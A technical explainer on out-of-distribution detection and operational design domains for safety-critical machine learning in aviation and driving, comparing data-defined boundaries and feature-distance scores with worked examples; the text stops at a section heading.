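# Using out-of-distribution detection to mark where a model can be trusted

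## Stated operating envelopes and boundaries learned from data

Out-of-distribution (OOD) detection methods identify, while a machine-learning model is in use, inputs that come from a different source than its training data. Neural networks tend to do well on data that resemble their training data and worse on other data, but they often report high confidence on both. *TRust Your GENerator (TRYGEN)* (2024), a paper on one such method, gives the example of a network trained only on handwritten digits, which will still answer with one of the ten digits when given a photograph of a person. An OOD detector is meant to flag the photograph before anyone acts on that answer.

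The older way to mark where a tool can be trusted is a stated operating envelope, a written description of the conditions the tool was designed for. In driving and aviation, this is called the operational design domain (ODD). Out-of-distribution (OOD) detection instead learns a boundary from the training data and checks each new input against it.

### The written statement

The term ODD comes from the car industry. SAE International, the engineering association whose document J3016 sets the vocabulary of automated driving, uses it for the operating conditions for which engineers specifically designed a driving automation system or one of its features. BSI's glossary entry *Operational design domain (ODD)* (2023) reproduces the definition, which mentions restrictions of environment, geography and time of day, and the required presence or absence of certain traffic or road characteristics.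 Standardland's entry *ODD* gives the example of a vehicle that may run only within a fixed area, in daylight, at no more than 25 mph. The latest edition of J3016, SAE International's *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2026), describes Levels 3 and 4 of its scale as automated driving under defined conditions, which somebody therefore has to define, and Level 5 as automated driving wherever a human could drive.

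The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) adopted the idea of an operational design domain (ODD) in a March 2024 concept paper on machine learning in aircraft and air traffic systems. EASA gives the whole system an "operational domain" and the part that contains the model its own, more detailed ODD. The ODD sets a range and a distribution for each parameter, and the range of one parameter may depend on the value of another.

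An example from aviation shows what such a document can look like. Dario, Chenevier and colleagues (2026), in *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning*, study a model that finds the runway in images from a landing aircraft. The core of its envelope is a "landing approach cone" with six parameters:

| Parameter | Range |
|---|---|
| Distance to the runway along the track | 0.08 to 3 nautical miles |
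| Vertical path angle | −3.8° to −2.2° |
| Lateral path angle | −4° to 4° |
| Roll | −10° to 10° |
| Pitch | −8° to 0° |
| Yaw | −10° to 10° |

The rest of the statement is in words. The runway must carry distinctive markings and be fully visible, the aircraft must be inside the cone of exactly one runway, and the landing must take place in clear daylight without fog or rain. An aircraft two miles out with a roll of 12° is outside the envelope, and a program that reads the position and attitude sensors can detect this with a single comparison. Engineers can also verify simple rules like this, and a regulator can certify them, which is a large part of their appeal.

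### Where the statement falls short

The model, however, receives an image rather than those six numbers. Even a 640 by 640 pixel colour image consists of more than 1.2 million numbers. If oil smears the lens, the image changes drastically even though the aircraft is still inside the cone.

The people who wrote the envelope listed the attributes that matter to a pilot or a safety engineer. In training, the network fitted whatever pixel patterns helped it predict the answer, perhaps the contrast between tarmac and grass or the sharpness of an edge. These patterns need not match the listed attributes. Dario and colleagues point out a further difficulty, which is that developers often turn to machine learning because nobody can fully specify the task, and they use examples in place of a specification. Asking the same developers to describe the model's domain completely raises the same difficulty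 again.

EASA partly closes the gap in its concept paper by letting applicants add parameters that describe the image itself, such as brightness, contrast or blur from a vibrating camera. It also accepts that some parameters will need "a semantic approach", especially in computer vision. But someone still has to think of each parameter. EASA calls an input a "novelty" if it lies inside the ODD by the existing parameters but would lie outside if a missing parameter were included. For example, low sun glaring off a runway still wet from an earlier shower would be a novelty if glare made the model fail and no one had listed it as a parameter.

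The problem extends beyond images. Christensen, Köster and colleagues (2026), in *Defining Operational Conditions for Safety-Critical AI-Based Systems from Data*, separate the parameters and their ranges (the "taxonomy" of an ODD) from the relations among them (its "ontology"), such as how safe landing speed depends on weather and visibility. Experts can often supply the ranges, but Christensen and colleagues consider the relations almost impossible to write down beforehand when they depend on something as complex as weather. Yet Stefani (2026) reports that EASA's guidelines require an applicant to demonstrate the "completeness" of the ODD, meaning verification across all the relevant conditions the system might meet. Werner (2026), in *Formulating a Learning Assurance Based Framework for AI Based Systems in Aviation*, notes that developers get no further guidance on how to define an ODD.

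### Letting the data draw the line

Christensen and colleagues at the German Aerospace Center propose building the envelope afterwards, from data that engineers have already collected. The result is a data-defined envelope, a boundary that a program computes from training or operating data. The program can compute it over recorded operating conditions, where each axis is a named quantity such as altitude or speed. It can also use the model's inputs, where the axes are pixels or, more often, features, the numbers that a neural network's inner layers compute from an input.

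In either case, the target is the support of the training source, meaning the region of input space where that source can produce inputs. The support can't be observed directly, only a finite sample from it, so a detector instead computes a score *s(x)* for how foreign the input *x* looks and raises an alarm when the score exceeds a threshold *τ*.

Most out-of-distribution scores are one of four kinds. A distance score measures how far the input is from the training examples or their centre. A density score is the density that a probability model of the training data assigns to the input, and inputs with low density are treated as out of distribution. A disagreement score measures how much the answers of several models trained for the same task differ on the input. A conformal score is the share of held-out examples from the training source that are at least as unusual as the input, according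 to any of the other three measures.

### Three regions

A detector of this kind marks the region of input space covered by the training data. That region is distinct from the written operating envelope and from the region where the model is accurate, so the detector's output does not by itself show whether an input is inside the envelope or whether the model is accurate there.

The stated envelope is the set of inputs that comply with the written conditions. The in-distribution region contains the inputs that come from the same source as the training data; everything else is out-of-distribution, or foreign. The model scope is the set of inputs on which a given model is acceptably accurate, wherever they come from. *TRYGEN* writes it as

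*S_f* = { *x* : *f(x)* = *Ω(x)* },

where *f* is the deployed model and *Ω* an oracle that returns the true answer for every input. For a model that predicts a quantity, the natural version asks for |*f(x)* − *Ω(x)*| to stay below some tolerance. Dario and colleagues, who credit the notion to Guérin and colleagues, call the model scope purely theoretical, since drawing it would take both the true answer and the model's answer for every possible input. It also belongs to one model only. Train a second network on the same data and its scope will differ, while the stated envelope and the in-distribution region stay where they were.

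*Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems* (Hodge, Paterson and Habli, 2025) gives the example of a traffic-sign reader in a car for the European market, which shows how the stated envelope can differ from the inputs the training data covers and from those the model gets right. A Chinese sign is outside the stated envelope. A rare European sign is inside it, but if only a handful of training images contain that sign, it is unlike almost everything the model learned from. The model can also misread a sign that the training set covers well, because the developers chose the training settings that gave the best overall score and the resulting model happened not to learn that sign. Dario and colleagues group such errors on familiar inputs with those caused by adversarial inputs, which an attacker has altered imperceptibly to cause an error, and concede that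 the reasons for such errors can rarely be understood.

The remaining mismatch is harmless. If no training image contains thin fog, a common sign seen through it is foreign to the training data, but the model may still read it without difficulty. This is not rare. In Dario and colleagues' runway experiment, a model trained only on images of clear conditions still handled about three in four images correctly under light artificial fog.

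Training data can also fall outside the stated envelope. Dario and colleagues checked the 12,212 synthetic training images in LARD, a dataset for runway detection, against the landing cone and found only 7,868 inside it. They removed the others before training. A detector fitted to the full dataset would have accepted approaches outside the stated envelope. They draw the in-distribution region as a subset of the ODD because safety authorities recommend collecting data that represent the ODD, but they acknowledge that the definitions don't guarantee this relationship.

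### Kinds of shift

Inputs can differ from the training data in different ways. Covariate shift is a change in how inputs look that leaves the correct answers the same. The distribution of inputs *p(x)* changes, while *p(y|x)*, the probability of each label given the input, does not. Hodge and colleagues give the example of a vision model trained on daytime images and used at night; a camera mounting that degrades and starts to vibrate, or heavier rain than expected, has a similar effect. Semantic shift is a change in what the inputs contain, such as a class of object that was not in the training data, or known objects interacting in unusual ways.

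If the true class is missing from a classifier's list of possible answers, every answer it can give is wrong. Under covariate shift, the true class is still on the list, and whether the classifier picks it depends on how well it generalises.

Some covariate shifts are also hard to detect. Hodge and colleagues give the example of two classes of points that drift towards the line separating them. Any single point may be one that the training source could have produced, so a detector that examines inputs one at a time may not flag it, even as the model makes more mistakes.

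### Two numbers for judging a detector

Researchers usually test a detector on a mixture of in-distribution and foreign inputs and report two figures. AUROC (the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) is the chance that a random foreign input scores as more foreign than a random in-distribution one. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect detector gives 1. FPR95 (the false positive rate at a 95% true positive rate) is the share of foreign inputs that the detector accepts when its threshold accepts 95% of in-distribution inputs, so lower is better. Accepted foreign inputs count as false positives because "in-distribution" is treated as the positive answer.

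Suppose twenty in-distribution inputs score 1, 2, 3 and so on up to 20, and five foreign inputs score 8.5, 15.5, 19.5, 25 and 30. Pairing each foreign input with each in-distribution input gives 20 × 5 = 100 pairs. The foreign input at 8.5 outscores eight of the twenty in-distribution inputs, the one at 15.5 outscores fifteen, the one at 19.5 outscores nineteen, and the last two outscore all twenty. The foreign input scores higher in 8 + 15 + 19 + 20 + 20 = 82 pairs, so the AUROC is 0.82. A threshold of 19 accepts nineteen of the twenty in-distribution inputs, or 95%. It also accepts two of the five foreign inputs, those at 8.5 and 15.5, so FPR95 is 40%.

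A detector can have an AUROC of 0.82 and still miss two foreign inputs in five, because AUROC averages over all possible thresholds, including many that no operator would choose. Neither the AUROC nor the miss rate reflects how rare foreign inputs are in service, and *TRYGEN* repeats an older warning that AUROC may be unsuitable when the two groups differ greatly in frequency. If 10 inputs in 1,000 are foreign, the detector above would raise about 50 alarms on ordinary inputs and 6 on foreign ones, so roughly one alarm in nine would be real. Both measures also evaluate the detector on where an input came from, whereas Dario and colleagues want any detector that reads the model's internals to be evaluated against the model's actual errors.

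### A dispute over names

Researchers disagree about what to call these detectors. Dario and colleagues reserve the name "OOD monitor" for a check on the input alone, or on data recorded with it, before the model has processed anything. They call a detector that reads the model's inner features or outputs an "out-of-model-scope" monitor. By this rule, most well-known OOD detectors, including those that measure distances between features, are misnamed. They draw the distinction because a feature reflects both the input and how the model interpreted it, so when a feature looks odd, an engineer cannot tell whether the input was unfamiliar or the model misread an ordinary one.

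Most of the machine-learning literature calls both kinds OOD detectors. Hodge and colleagues adopt a broader "generalized OOD" view that also includes outlier, novelty and anomaly detection. *TRYGEN* notes that many people use "out-of-distribution" and "out-of-model-scope" interchangeably, but prefers the second term because it is more precise.

The stricter rule helps with diagnosis, but it classifies some cases oddly. Dario and colleagues accept that recognising a semantic shift takes a method complex enough to interpret what an image shows. In practice, that may well mean a second neural network. The same distance calculation would then count as an OOD monitor when applied to the second network's features and as a model-scope monitor when applied to the first's. From here on, "OOD detector" has its common, broad meaning of any method that scores how foreign an input is, whether from the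 raw input, the features or the outputs. "Model scope" refers only to the region where the model is accurate.

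## Draw the boundary from recorded operating conditions

A data-defined envelope is easiest to build when a few measured numbers describe the operating conditions. Aircraft already record speed, altitude and vertical rate, so each moment of past operation can be treated as a point with those three coordinates, and the envelope is a boundary drawn around all the points.

### Ranges and convex hulls

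The simplest boundary is an allowed range for each input. In *Towards On-Board Implementation of ML-Based Helicopter Weight Estimator*, Valot, Mechouche and colleagues (2026) use ranges for a neural network that estimates a helicopter's take-off weight, which no on-board sensor measures. The network reads 14 flight parameters over 25 time steps, two per second, and a set of rules marks its estimate invalid when the inputs fall outside these ranges. Engineers can narrow a range where training data are sparse or the model performs badly.

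Recorded data rarely cover every combination of values within their ranges, so checking each variable separately can accept conditions that were never recorded. Suppose a helicopter's records contain speeds up to 90 metres per second and altitudes up to 6,000 metres, but never both maximums at once. Separate range checks would still accept that combination.

The convex hull cuts off such empty corners. It is the smallest convex region that contains every record; in two dimensions, it looks like a rubber band stretched around the points. Every point inside it is a weighted average of records, so engineers often call a prediction inside the hull interpolation and one outside it extrapolation. But the hull also includes any holes in the data and the gaps between separate clusters.

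Schweidtmann, Weber and colleagues (2020), in *Obey validity limits of data-driven models*, measured how large an error this can cause. They trained small neural networks to imitate a known function of two inputs, using eight differently shaped sets of training points. An optimiser then searched inside a boundary for the input with the lowest predicted value. When the points formed a banana shape and the boundary was their convex hull, the optimiser chose an input in an area with no data, where the prediction was wrong by 8.52. Inside a tighter boundary, drawn by a one-class support vector machine (explained below), the error was 0.11. Optimisation makes the problem worse because it seeks out places where the network's prediction is wrongly low. For three of the eight shapes, the choice of boundary made almost no difference.

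Real operating data can also have an irregular shape. Schweidtmann and colleagues found several holes and a separate cluster in 20-dimensional data from an Italian sulphur recovery plant.

*Uncertainty in the era of machine learning for atomistic modeling* (2025) calls hulls impractical for large, high-dimensional tasks because they take too much computation. A hull can also be too small. *A Closer Look at the Learnability of Out-of-Distribution (OOD) Detection* (2025) shows that in two or more dimensions, the hull of any finite sample may contain only a small fraction of the source's probability, even if the true support is convex. For example, if a source produces nearly all its points on the rim of a disc, the hull of a sample is a polygon that touches the rim only at its corners, so almost every new point lands outside it.

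### A kernel around every record

Christensen and colleagues build their boundary from the records. In the version they published in January 2026, the program set each kernel's width from the distance to the nearest neighbouring record, using constants chosen by hand. In the October revision, the program also derives those constants from the data.

Each retained record becomes an anchor point. Around it the program places a kernel, a bell-shaped function equal to 1 at the anchor and falling towards 0 with distance. The value of the kernel at an input *x* is the local affinity:

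*αᵢ(x)* = exp( −½ Σₖ (*xₖ* − *xᵢₖ*)² / *vᵢₖ* )

Here *xᵢₖ* is the position of anchor *i* on axis *k*, and *vᵢₖ* is the square of the kernel's width along that axis. The program first rescales every axis, since otherwise a difference of 100 feet would count for more than a difference of 50 seconds. It then combines the local affinities into one number:

*α(x)* = 1 − ∏(1 − *αᵢ(x)*)

The combined affinity is the probability that at least one anchor covers *x*, if we treat each local affinity as the independent probability that its anchor does. A high affinity means that *x* is familiar, so the detector raises an alarm when *α(x)* falls below the threshold.

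For example, two anchors might lie on a line at 0 and 1, each with a width of 1. A point at 0.5 has a local affinity of 0.882 to each anchor, and its combined affinity is 1 − 0.118² = 0.986. A point at 3 has local affinities of 0.011 and 0.135, which combine to 0.145. A threshold of 0.5 on the combined affinity would accept the first point and reject the second.

The widths come from the distances between neighbouring anchors:

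*vᵢₖ* = (*κ* − *λ*) exp(−*η dᵢₖ*) + *λ*

In this formula, *dᵢₖ* is the distance from anchor *i* to its nearest neighbour, either overall or along axis *k*, *d̃* is the median nearest-neighbour distance, and *N* is the number of anchors. In the standard setting, *κ* = *d̃*² ln *N* is the upper limit on the squared width, *η* = 1/*d̃* controls how fast the width falls as *dᵢₖ* grows, and *λ* is a tiny minimum. With 1,000 anchors, an anchor whose nearest neighbour is at the median distance gets a width of about 1.6 *d̃*, while one whose nearest neighbour is five times as far away gets only about 0.2 *d̃*. A stray record, which may be a sensor fault, therefore adds very little to the accepted region.

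If the constants are set by hand and stay fixed, more data can push the boundary outwards, because thousands of tiny affinities can add up to a large one. Making *κ* shrink as anchors accumulate solves this problem. Christensen and colleagues ran a test on a region ten units across. With fixed constants, the farthest wrongly accepted point moved from 1.0 to 3.4 units outside the true boundary as they added anchors. When they derived the constants from the data instead, that distance shrank to 0.1 units.

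Engineers may also have a list of conditions known to be bad. The program finds the bad point with the highest affinity, picks the kernel that contributes most there, and multiplies that kernel's squared widths by a factor below 1. It repeats this until the affinity at every bad point is below a chosen limit. In the two-anchor example, suppose 3 is a bad point and the limit is 0.05. Halving the squared width of the kernel at 1 lowers the affinity at 3 from 0.145 to 0.029. It also lowers the affinity at 2 from 0.66 to 0.45, so a threshold of 0.5 now rejects 2, even though it was not listed as bad.

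Repeated records pull the median neighbour distance towards zero and distort every width, so the program merges records whose differences are too small for the sensors to detect. It also works with the logarithm of 1 − *α*, because in one aviation test ordinary arithmetic rounded the affinity to exactly 1 for 26% of the points. Finally, it applies a conformal calculation to held-back records to set a threshold that limits how often it rejects ordinary conditions.

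### How it compares with other boundaries

A one-class support vector machine also draws its boundary with kernels. It maps the records into a space with many more dimensions and finds the flat surface that separates them from the origin by the widest margin. Back in the original space, it accepts *x* when

Σᵢ *aᵢ K(xᵢ, x)* ≥ *ρ*,

where *K* is the kernel and training determines the weights *aᵢ* and the offset *ρ*. Most weights are usually zero, so only records on or outside the boundary matter. A setting *ν* caps the share of training records left outside, which lets the method ignore outliers. *Computing High-dimensional Confidence Sets for Arbitrary Distributions* (2025) notes that, under a suitable mapping, this is equivalent to support vector data description, another common one-class method.

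Kernel density estimation averages the kernels instead to produce a probability density. Because a density must integrate to 1, recording many more hours of cruise lowers the estimated density of a rare but legitimate climb. Adding cruise records can't lower the climb's combined affinity as long as the kernel widths stay the same.

Christensen and colleagues compared these methods on artificial regions with known boundaries, using 1,000 anchors each. Precision is the share of accepted points that are inside the region, and recall is the share of points inside the region that the method accepts. The table gives the area under the precision–recall curve, which summarises both across all thresholds. A perfect score is 1.

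| Method | Square with a corner cut off | Ring | Two discs | Banana | Five dimensions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Combined affinity | 0.992 | 0.990 | 0.985 | 0.970 | 0.856 |
| Kernel density estimate | 0.996 | 0.995 | 0.996 | 0.986 | 0.692 |
| Gaussian mixture | 0.998 | 0.998 | 0.997 | 0.983 | 0.882 |
| One-class support vector machine | 0.995 | 0.817 | 0.997 | 0.337 | 0.868 |
| Convex hull | 0.988 | 0.901 | 0.482 | 0.332 | 0.632 |

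Kernel density estimation performs slightly better than the new method on all four two-dimensional shapes, and so does a Gaussian mixture, which models the data as a sum of a few bell curves. Christensen and colleagues claim only that their method is competitive. It appeals to a certifier because the same records give the same boundary in whatever order the program reads them, and because engineers can make the boundary exclude known bad points.

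The support vector machine scored only 0.337 on the banana, although it succeeded on the banana-shaped data of Schweidtmann and colleagues. The most likely explanation is the kernel width. Schweidtmann and colleagues tuned it by watching how many records ended up on the boundary, and they warn that choosing it automatically is hard. Christensen and colleagues chose the setting with the largest average margin on the training data, which may favour a loose fit. The poor score may therefore reflect the tuning rule more than the method.

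The hull's weakness also depends on the shape of the region. On the ring, at a fixed threshold, the hull and the affinity boundary overlap the true region about equally well, because the hole is only a sixteenth of the disc. But the hull's mistakes lie farther outside the true region, at an average of 0.36 units from its boundary, compared with 0.14 for the affinity boundary's mistakes.

### Tests on aircraft collision avoidance

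The aviation tests use two simplified collision-avoidance systems in which neural networks replace very large decision tables. The vertical system, VCAS, issues advisories to the pilot to climb or descend, and the horizontal system, HCAS, issues advisories to turn left or right. The stated VCAS envelope covers relative altitudes within 3,000 feet, vertical rates of the pilot's own aircraft within 3,000 feet per minute, times up to 40 seconds before the closest approach to an intruder in level flight, and the system's previous advisory. HCAS has seven parameters, including distance, bearing and both aircraft's speeds.

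Christensen and colleagues used 622,110 anchors for VCAS and 385,925 for HCAS, and tested each boundary on a million points drawn from inside and around the stated envelope. Precision stayed above 0.99 for both systems. At the calibrated threshold, recall was 0.592 for VCAS and 0.461 for HCAS, so each boundary left out roughly half of the stated envelope.

They attribute the low recall to the records, which don't cover large parts of the stated ranges. This is a fair defence of the algorithm, which had no evidence about those parts. The test points were spread over the envelope without regard to how often aircraft meet such conditions, so the low recall doesn't mean that half of all encounters would set off an alarm. An operator would still need either more data or a reason to trust the model in the parts the records don't cover.

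High precision is less impressive than it sounds, because a detector that accepted every test point would have had a precision of about 0.79 on VCAS and 0.74 on HCAS, the shares of points inside the stated envelopes. Both envelopes are also boxes with no relations between parameters, so checking each parameter's range would reproduce them exactly. The test shows that the method rarely reaches beyond the stated limits, but it does not measure whether the method captures relations between parameters, which was the reason for using data.

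Another experiment comes closer to that purpose. The team excluded a region of the VCAS space where the aircraft are within 300 feet vertically and at most 8 seconds from their closest approach. The convex hull of the remaining records wrongly accepted 54.7% of test points from that region, while the affinity boundary accepted 4.2%. That rate fell to 0.55% when the team supplied points from the region as known bad examples. Nobody would have such examples for an unlabelled gap, so 4.2% is the better guide to how the boundary would perform there.

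The method also works with far less data. With only 5,000 randomly chosen VCAS anchors, precision and overlap with the stated envelope stayed within 0.002 of the full result. On HCAS, the kernels handle two kinds of input crudely. They treat bearings of 179° and −179° as nearly a full circle apart, although they differ by two degrees, and they treat the numerical codes of past advisories as distances, although the codes are only category labels. It would be better to re-encode angles and categories before building such a detector.

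### Sparse data in five dimensions

Results are much weaker on the artificial five-dimensional region. The affinity method ranks third there, and at a threshold of 0.5 it accepts 86.4% of the points outside the region. In five dimensions many more anchors lie within a few neighbour distances of any point, and their small affinities add up until almost every point scores close to 1.

Calibrating the threshold fixes much of the problem. Across the cut square, the ring and the five-dimensional region, thresholds set from held-back records excluded between 93.6% and 99.8% of outside points. The scores therefore still ranked points usefully, but 0.5 was a very poor threshold. Narrower kernels also help. Dividing the width multiplier by the square root of the number of dimensions raised the overlap with the true region, measured as shared area or volume divided by the combined total, from under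 0.03 to between 0.22 and 0.29. A hand-picked multiplier gave an overlap of 0.645. Christensen and colleagues leave a principled rule for setting the width to future work.

They also prove that the boundary converges to the true region as anchors accumulate. The proof assumes that anchors fall evenly across the region, but real flights cluster around routine conditions. Even with only five dimensions, filling the same proportion of the space takes far more points than with two.

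### Dense data and safe operation

Even a perfect boundary of this kind shows where data are dense, which may not be where operation is safe, as Christensen and colleagues acknowledge. If crews often flew unstable approaches and the recorder stored them, those approaches become anchors and stay inside the envelope unless someone labels them as bad. A safe manoeuvre that nobody has recorded stays outside the envelope.

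Experts are therefore still needed. In *Data-centric Operational Design Domain Characterization for Machine Learning-based Aeronautical Products*, Kaakai, Adibhatla and Pai (2023) had already proposed a data-centred way to describe aviation envelopes, in which people define the parameters explicitly and sort the data by its effect on the system. Some relations can also come from physics. In *From High-Dimensional Spaces to Verifiable ODD Coverage for Safety-Critical AI-Based Systems*, Stefani, Christensen and colleagues (2026) used the geometry of vertical encounters to remove about 60% of the parameter combinations that would need testing for a collision-avoidance system. For instance, an engineer can work out without any flight records that two aircraft far apart in altitude can't collide if they are only a few seconds from their closest approach.

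### Does a neural detector need its own envelope?

Christensen and colleagues exclude neural networks from their comparison on principle. A neural detector is itself a trained model that works well only under certain conditions, so it would need its own operational design domain. A second neural detector used to monitor that domain would need one too.

The worry is well supported. *How to Certify Machine Learning Based Safety-critical Systems?* (2021), a literature review, observes that researchers test most OOD detectors on only a few foreign datasets, with no guarantee for other kinds of foreign input, and judges this insufficient for safety-critical use. The affinity method does offer one guarantee, which is that its score must fall towards zero far enough from every anchor. An engineer can calculate the distance required, whereas an ordinary neural network can be confidently wrong at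 any distance from its training data.

But even a fixed formula needs an envelope. The affinity boundary depends on working sensors, well-chosen parameters and dense enough data. Its failure at the 0.5 threshold in five dimensions shows what can happen when engineers use a setting outside the conditions that suit it. Still, the method's assumptions are easier to state and check than those of a neural network.

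A kernel boundary fitted to unlabelled flight records could arguably also fall outside the scope of ED-324, an aviation standard, even though it isn't a neural network. Valot and colleagues, who follow ED-324, note that it does not currently cover unsupervised learning (learning from unlabelled data). They place a learned OOD detector outside the certified machine-learning part of their helicopter system.

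The argument is also strongest when a detector is the only safeguard. *White Paper Machine Learning in Certified Systems* (2021) describes surrounding an untrusted model with several monitors, which check things like input ranges, outputs and internal states. A neural detector with blind spots can still be useful there if the other monitors catch some of what it misses. For camera images, there may be little alternative to a neural network, because raw pixels don't provide a short list of meaningful numbers on which to place anchors, and the usual way to get one is to run the image through such a network.

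## Score an input by its distance from the training data

Engineers usually measure the distance between images by comparing features from a trained classifier's penultimate layer, the last one before the class scores. They run the training set through the classifier once and record each image's features *φ(x)*. For a new image, the detector computes the same features and measures their distance from the recorded ones. The classifier needs no retraining. ResNet-18, a small convolutional network, has 512 such features, and the larger ResNet-50 has 2,048.

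### Distance to the nearest class mean

Lee, Lee and colleagues (2018), in *A Simple Unified Framework for Detecting Out-of-Distribution Samples and Adversarial Attacks*, described each class by its mean and all classes together by one covariance matrix, which records how much the features vary and which of them vary together. For *N* training examples, *N_c* of them in class *c*, the procedure is:

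1. Average the features of each class: *μ_c* = (1/*N_c*) Σ *φ(xᵢ)*, summing over the examples in class *c*.
2. Pool the deviations from the class means: *V* = (1/*N*) Σ (*φ(xᵢ)* − *μ_c*)(*φ(xᵢ)* − *μ_c*)ᵀ, summing over all examples, each with the mean of its own class.
3. Score a new input by its squared Mahalanobis distance to the nearest mean: *s(x)* = min over *c* of (*φ(x)* − *μ_c*)ᵀ *V*⁻¹ (*φ(x)* − *μ_c*).

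The inverse matrix *V*⁻¹ divides each squared deviation by the variance in its direction, so a small deviation adds a lot to the distance where the training features hardly vary. Suppose there are two features and two classes, with means (0, 0) and (4, 0) and shared variances of 1 and 0.04. In ordinary distance, the point (2, 0) is 2 units from the nearest mean and (0, 1) is only 1 unit away. But their squared Mahalanobis distances are 2²/1 = 4 and 1²/0.04 = 25, so (0, 1) is farther from the training data by this measure, at five standard deviations from the nearest mean.

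The score assumes that the features of each class fill an ellipsoid and that all the ellipsoids have the same size, shape and orientation. Lee and colleagues based this on the fact that if the features of each class follow a Gaussian distribution with a common covariance, the class probabilities take exactly the form that a classifier's final softmax layer computes. The converse doesn't hold, since a softmax layer can sit on top of features of any shape, and Lee and colleagues wrote only that the features might be Gaussian. In *Out-of-Distribution Detection with Deep Nearest Neighbors*, Sun, Ming and colleagues (2022) later found that every class of one network's features failed a normality test.

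### Subtracting what the classes share

Benchmarks divide out-of-distribution data into near and far. In *OpenOOD* (2022), a standard test suite, near data differ from the training data only in content, while far data also look obviously different. For a classifier trained on CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs in 100 classes, images from CIFAR-10, which has ten different classes, are near, and photographs of house numbers are far.

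Ren, Fort and colleagues (2021), in *A Simple Fix to Mahalanobis Distance for Improving Near-OOD Detection*, examined why the Mahalanobis score struggles with near data. They split the distance into independent directions, ordered by variance. With CIFAR-100 as training data and CIFAR-10 as foreign data, the two sets differed clearly in the top 120 directions and hardly at all in the rest. But the score adds up all the directions, so the many uninformative ones drowned out the others. Their relative Mahalanobis score subtracts a background distance:

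*s(x)* = min over *c* of [*d_c(x)* − *d₀(x)*]

Here *d_c* is the squared Mahalanobis distance to class *c*, and *d₀* is the squared Mahalanobis distance to a single Gaussian fitted to all the training features, regardless of class. In directions where the classes don't differ, the two terms nearly cancel. AUROC on this pair of datasets rose from 0.75 to 0.81.

The cancellation can also hide a large deviation, as the two-class example shows. If the classes are equally large, the background Gaussian has mean (2, 0) and variances 5 and 0.04. The point (2, 0) now scores 4 − 0 = 4, and (0, 1) scores 25 − 25.8 = −0.8, the same as the class mean (0, 0). The relative score therefore misses a deviation of five standard deviations, which a broken camera might produce, because the deviation lies in a direction that doesn't separate the classes.

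The gain also depends on the network. After Ren and colleagues fine-tuned a large pretrained vision transformer on CIFAR-100, the plain score reached 0.944 and the relative score 0.931. They suggest that fine-tuning had removed most of the uninformative directions.

### Distance to the nearest examples

Sun and colleagues dropped the ellipsoids and kept the examples themselves. Their detector divides each feature vector by its length, giving *z* = *φ(x)*/‖*φ(x)*‖, and sorts the training vectors by distance from the new one. The score is the distance to the *k*-th nearest:

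*s(x)* = ‖*z* − *z₍ₖ₎*‖

Nearest-neighbour distance can handle classes whose shape a mean summarises poorly. Suppose one class has features in two clumps on a line, at −3.2, −3 and −2.8 and at 2.8, 3 and 3.2. Its mean is 0, in the gap between the clumps, and its variance is about 9. The squared Mahalanobis distance is 0 for a new point at 0 and about 1.1 for a new point at 3.1, so the point in the gap wrongly scores as closer to the training data. With *k* = 2 and no normalisation, the nearest-neighbour distances are 2.8 and 0.1, which correctly puts the point in the gap farther away. A mean is also a poor summary of a curved class. If the examples lie along a half-circle of radius 1, their mean is inside the bend, 0.36 from the nearest example, while nearest-neighbour distance is small only near the curve.

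Too large a *k* can undo this advantage. With *k* = 4 in the two-clump example, the fourth neighbour of 3.1 is in the other clump, 5.9 away, while the fourth neighbour of 0 is only 3 away, so 3.1 is again wrongly ranked as farther from the training data than 0. A very small *k* lets a few stray or mislabelled examples make their surroundings look familiar. Sun and colleagues chose *k* by validation, using 50 for CIFAR-10, 200 for CIFAR-100 and 1,000 for ImageNet, which has more than a million photographs in 1,000 classes.

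The method makes no assumption about the shape of the training data, but using a single threshold assumes that a given distance is equally unusual everywhere. A class with widely scattered examples will therefore raise more false alarms than a compact one. *STOOD-X Methodology* (Sevillano-García, Luengo and Herrera, 2025) instead applies a statistical rank test to the neighbour distances, which gives a score that can be interpreted in terms of probability.

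### Boxes around the features

Box tests apply the range checks of the previous section to a network's features. In *Outside the Box*, Henzinger, Lukina and Schilling (2019) collected the features of correctly classified training examples, split each class into clusters and recorded the minimum and maximum of every feature in each cluster. These ranges form a box around the cluster. When the network predicts a class for a new input, the detector accepts the input if its features fall inside any of that class's boxes and raises an alarm otherwise. In their example with two features, five training examples give a box from 0 to 0.04 on the first feature and from 0.27 to 0.39 on the second, so an input with features 0.02 and 0.45 sets off the alarm.

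A box doesn't capture correlations between the features of a cluster, so it includes corners where no example lies. Using more clusters makes the boxes tighter but their edges unreliable. If a cluster has 71 examples, a new member has a 2 in 72 chance of setting a new minimum or maximum on any one feature. Over 512 features, that comes to about 14 violations for an ordinary input, so a strict test on small clusters would reject nearly everything.

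Yahiaoui, Daniel and colleagues (2026) replaced the yes-or-no test with a graded score in *Bounding Box Anomaly Scoring for simple and efficient Out-of-Distribution detection*. For each box, their program counts the features that fall outside it, or adds up how far outside they are, and then takes the lowest total among the boxes of a class. It can also average these totals over all classes, weighted by the network's probability for each class. For a model that predicts a quantity rather than a class, they suggest treating the training data as one group.

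### Memory and time

The table estimates the memory needed for a training set of 1,000 classes with 1,000 images each, 2,048 features per image and four bytes per number. It assumes 31 boxes per class, following Yahiaoui and colleagues' rule of using the square root of the class size.

| Score | Stored data | Memory | Work per new input |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mahalanobis | Class means, one matrix | 25 MB | 6 million multiplications |
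| Relative Mahalanobis | The same, plus an overall mean and matrix | 42 MB | 10 million multiplications |
| Nearest neighbour | Every feature vector | 8.2 GB | 2 billion multiplications |
| Boxes | Two limits per feature and box | 510 MB | 130,000 comparisons |

Sampling reduces the time and memory that the nearest-neighbour score needs. Sun and colleagues kept a random 1% of ImageNet's training vectors and reduced *k* from 1,000 to 10. FPR95 rose only from 38.5% to 39.2%, and the time per image fell from 10.5 to 7.0 milliseconds, which is no longer than a detector that uses only the network's output takes. The same sampling would shrink 8.2 GB of stored vectors to 82 MB, but it could leave a rare class with almost no stored examples.

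### Normalising the features

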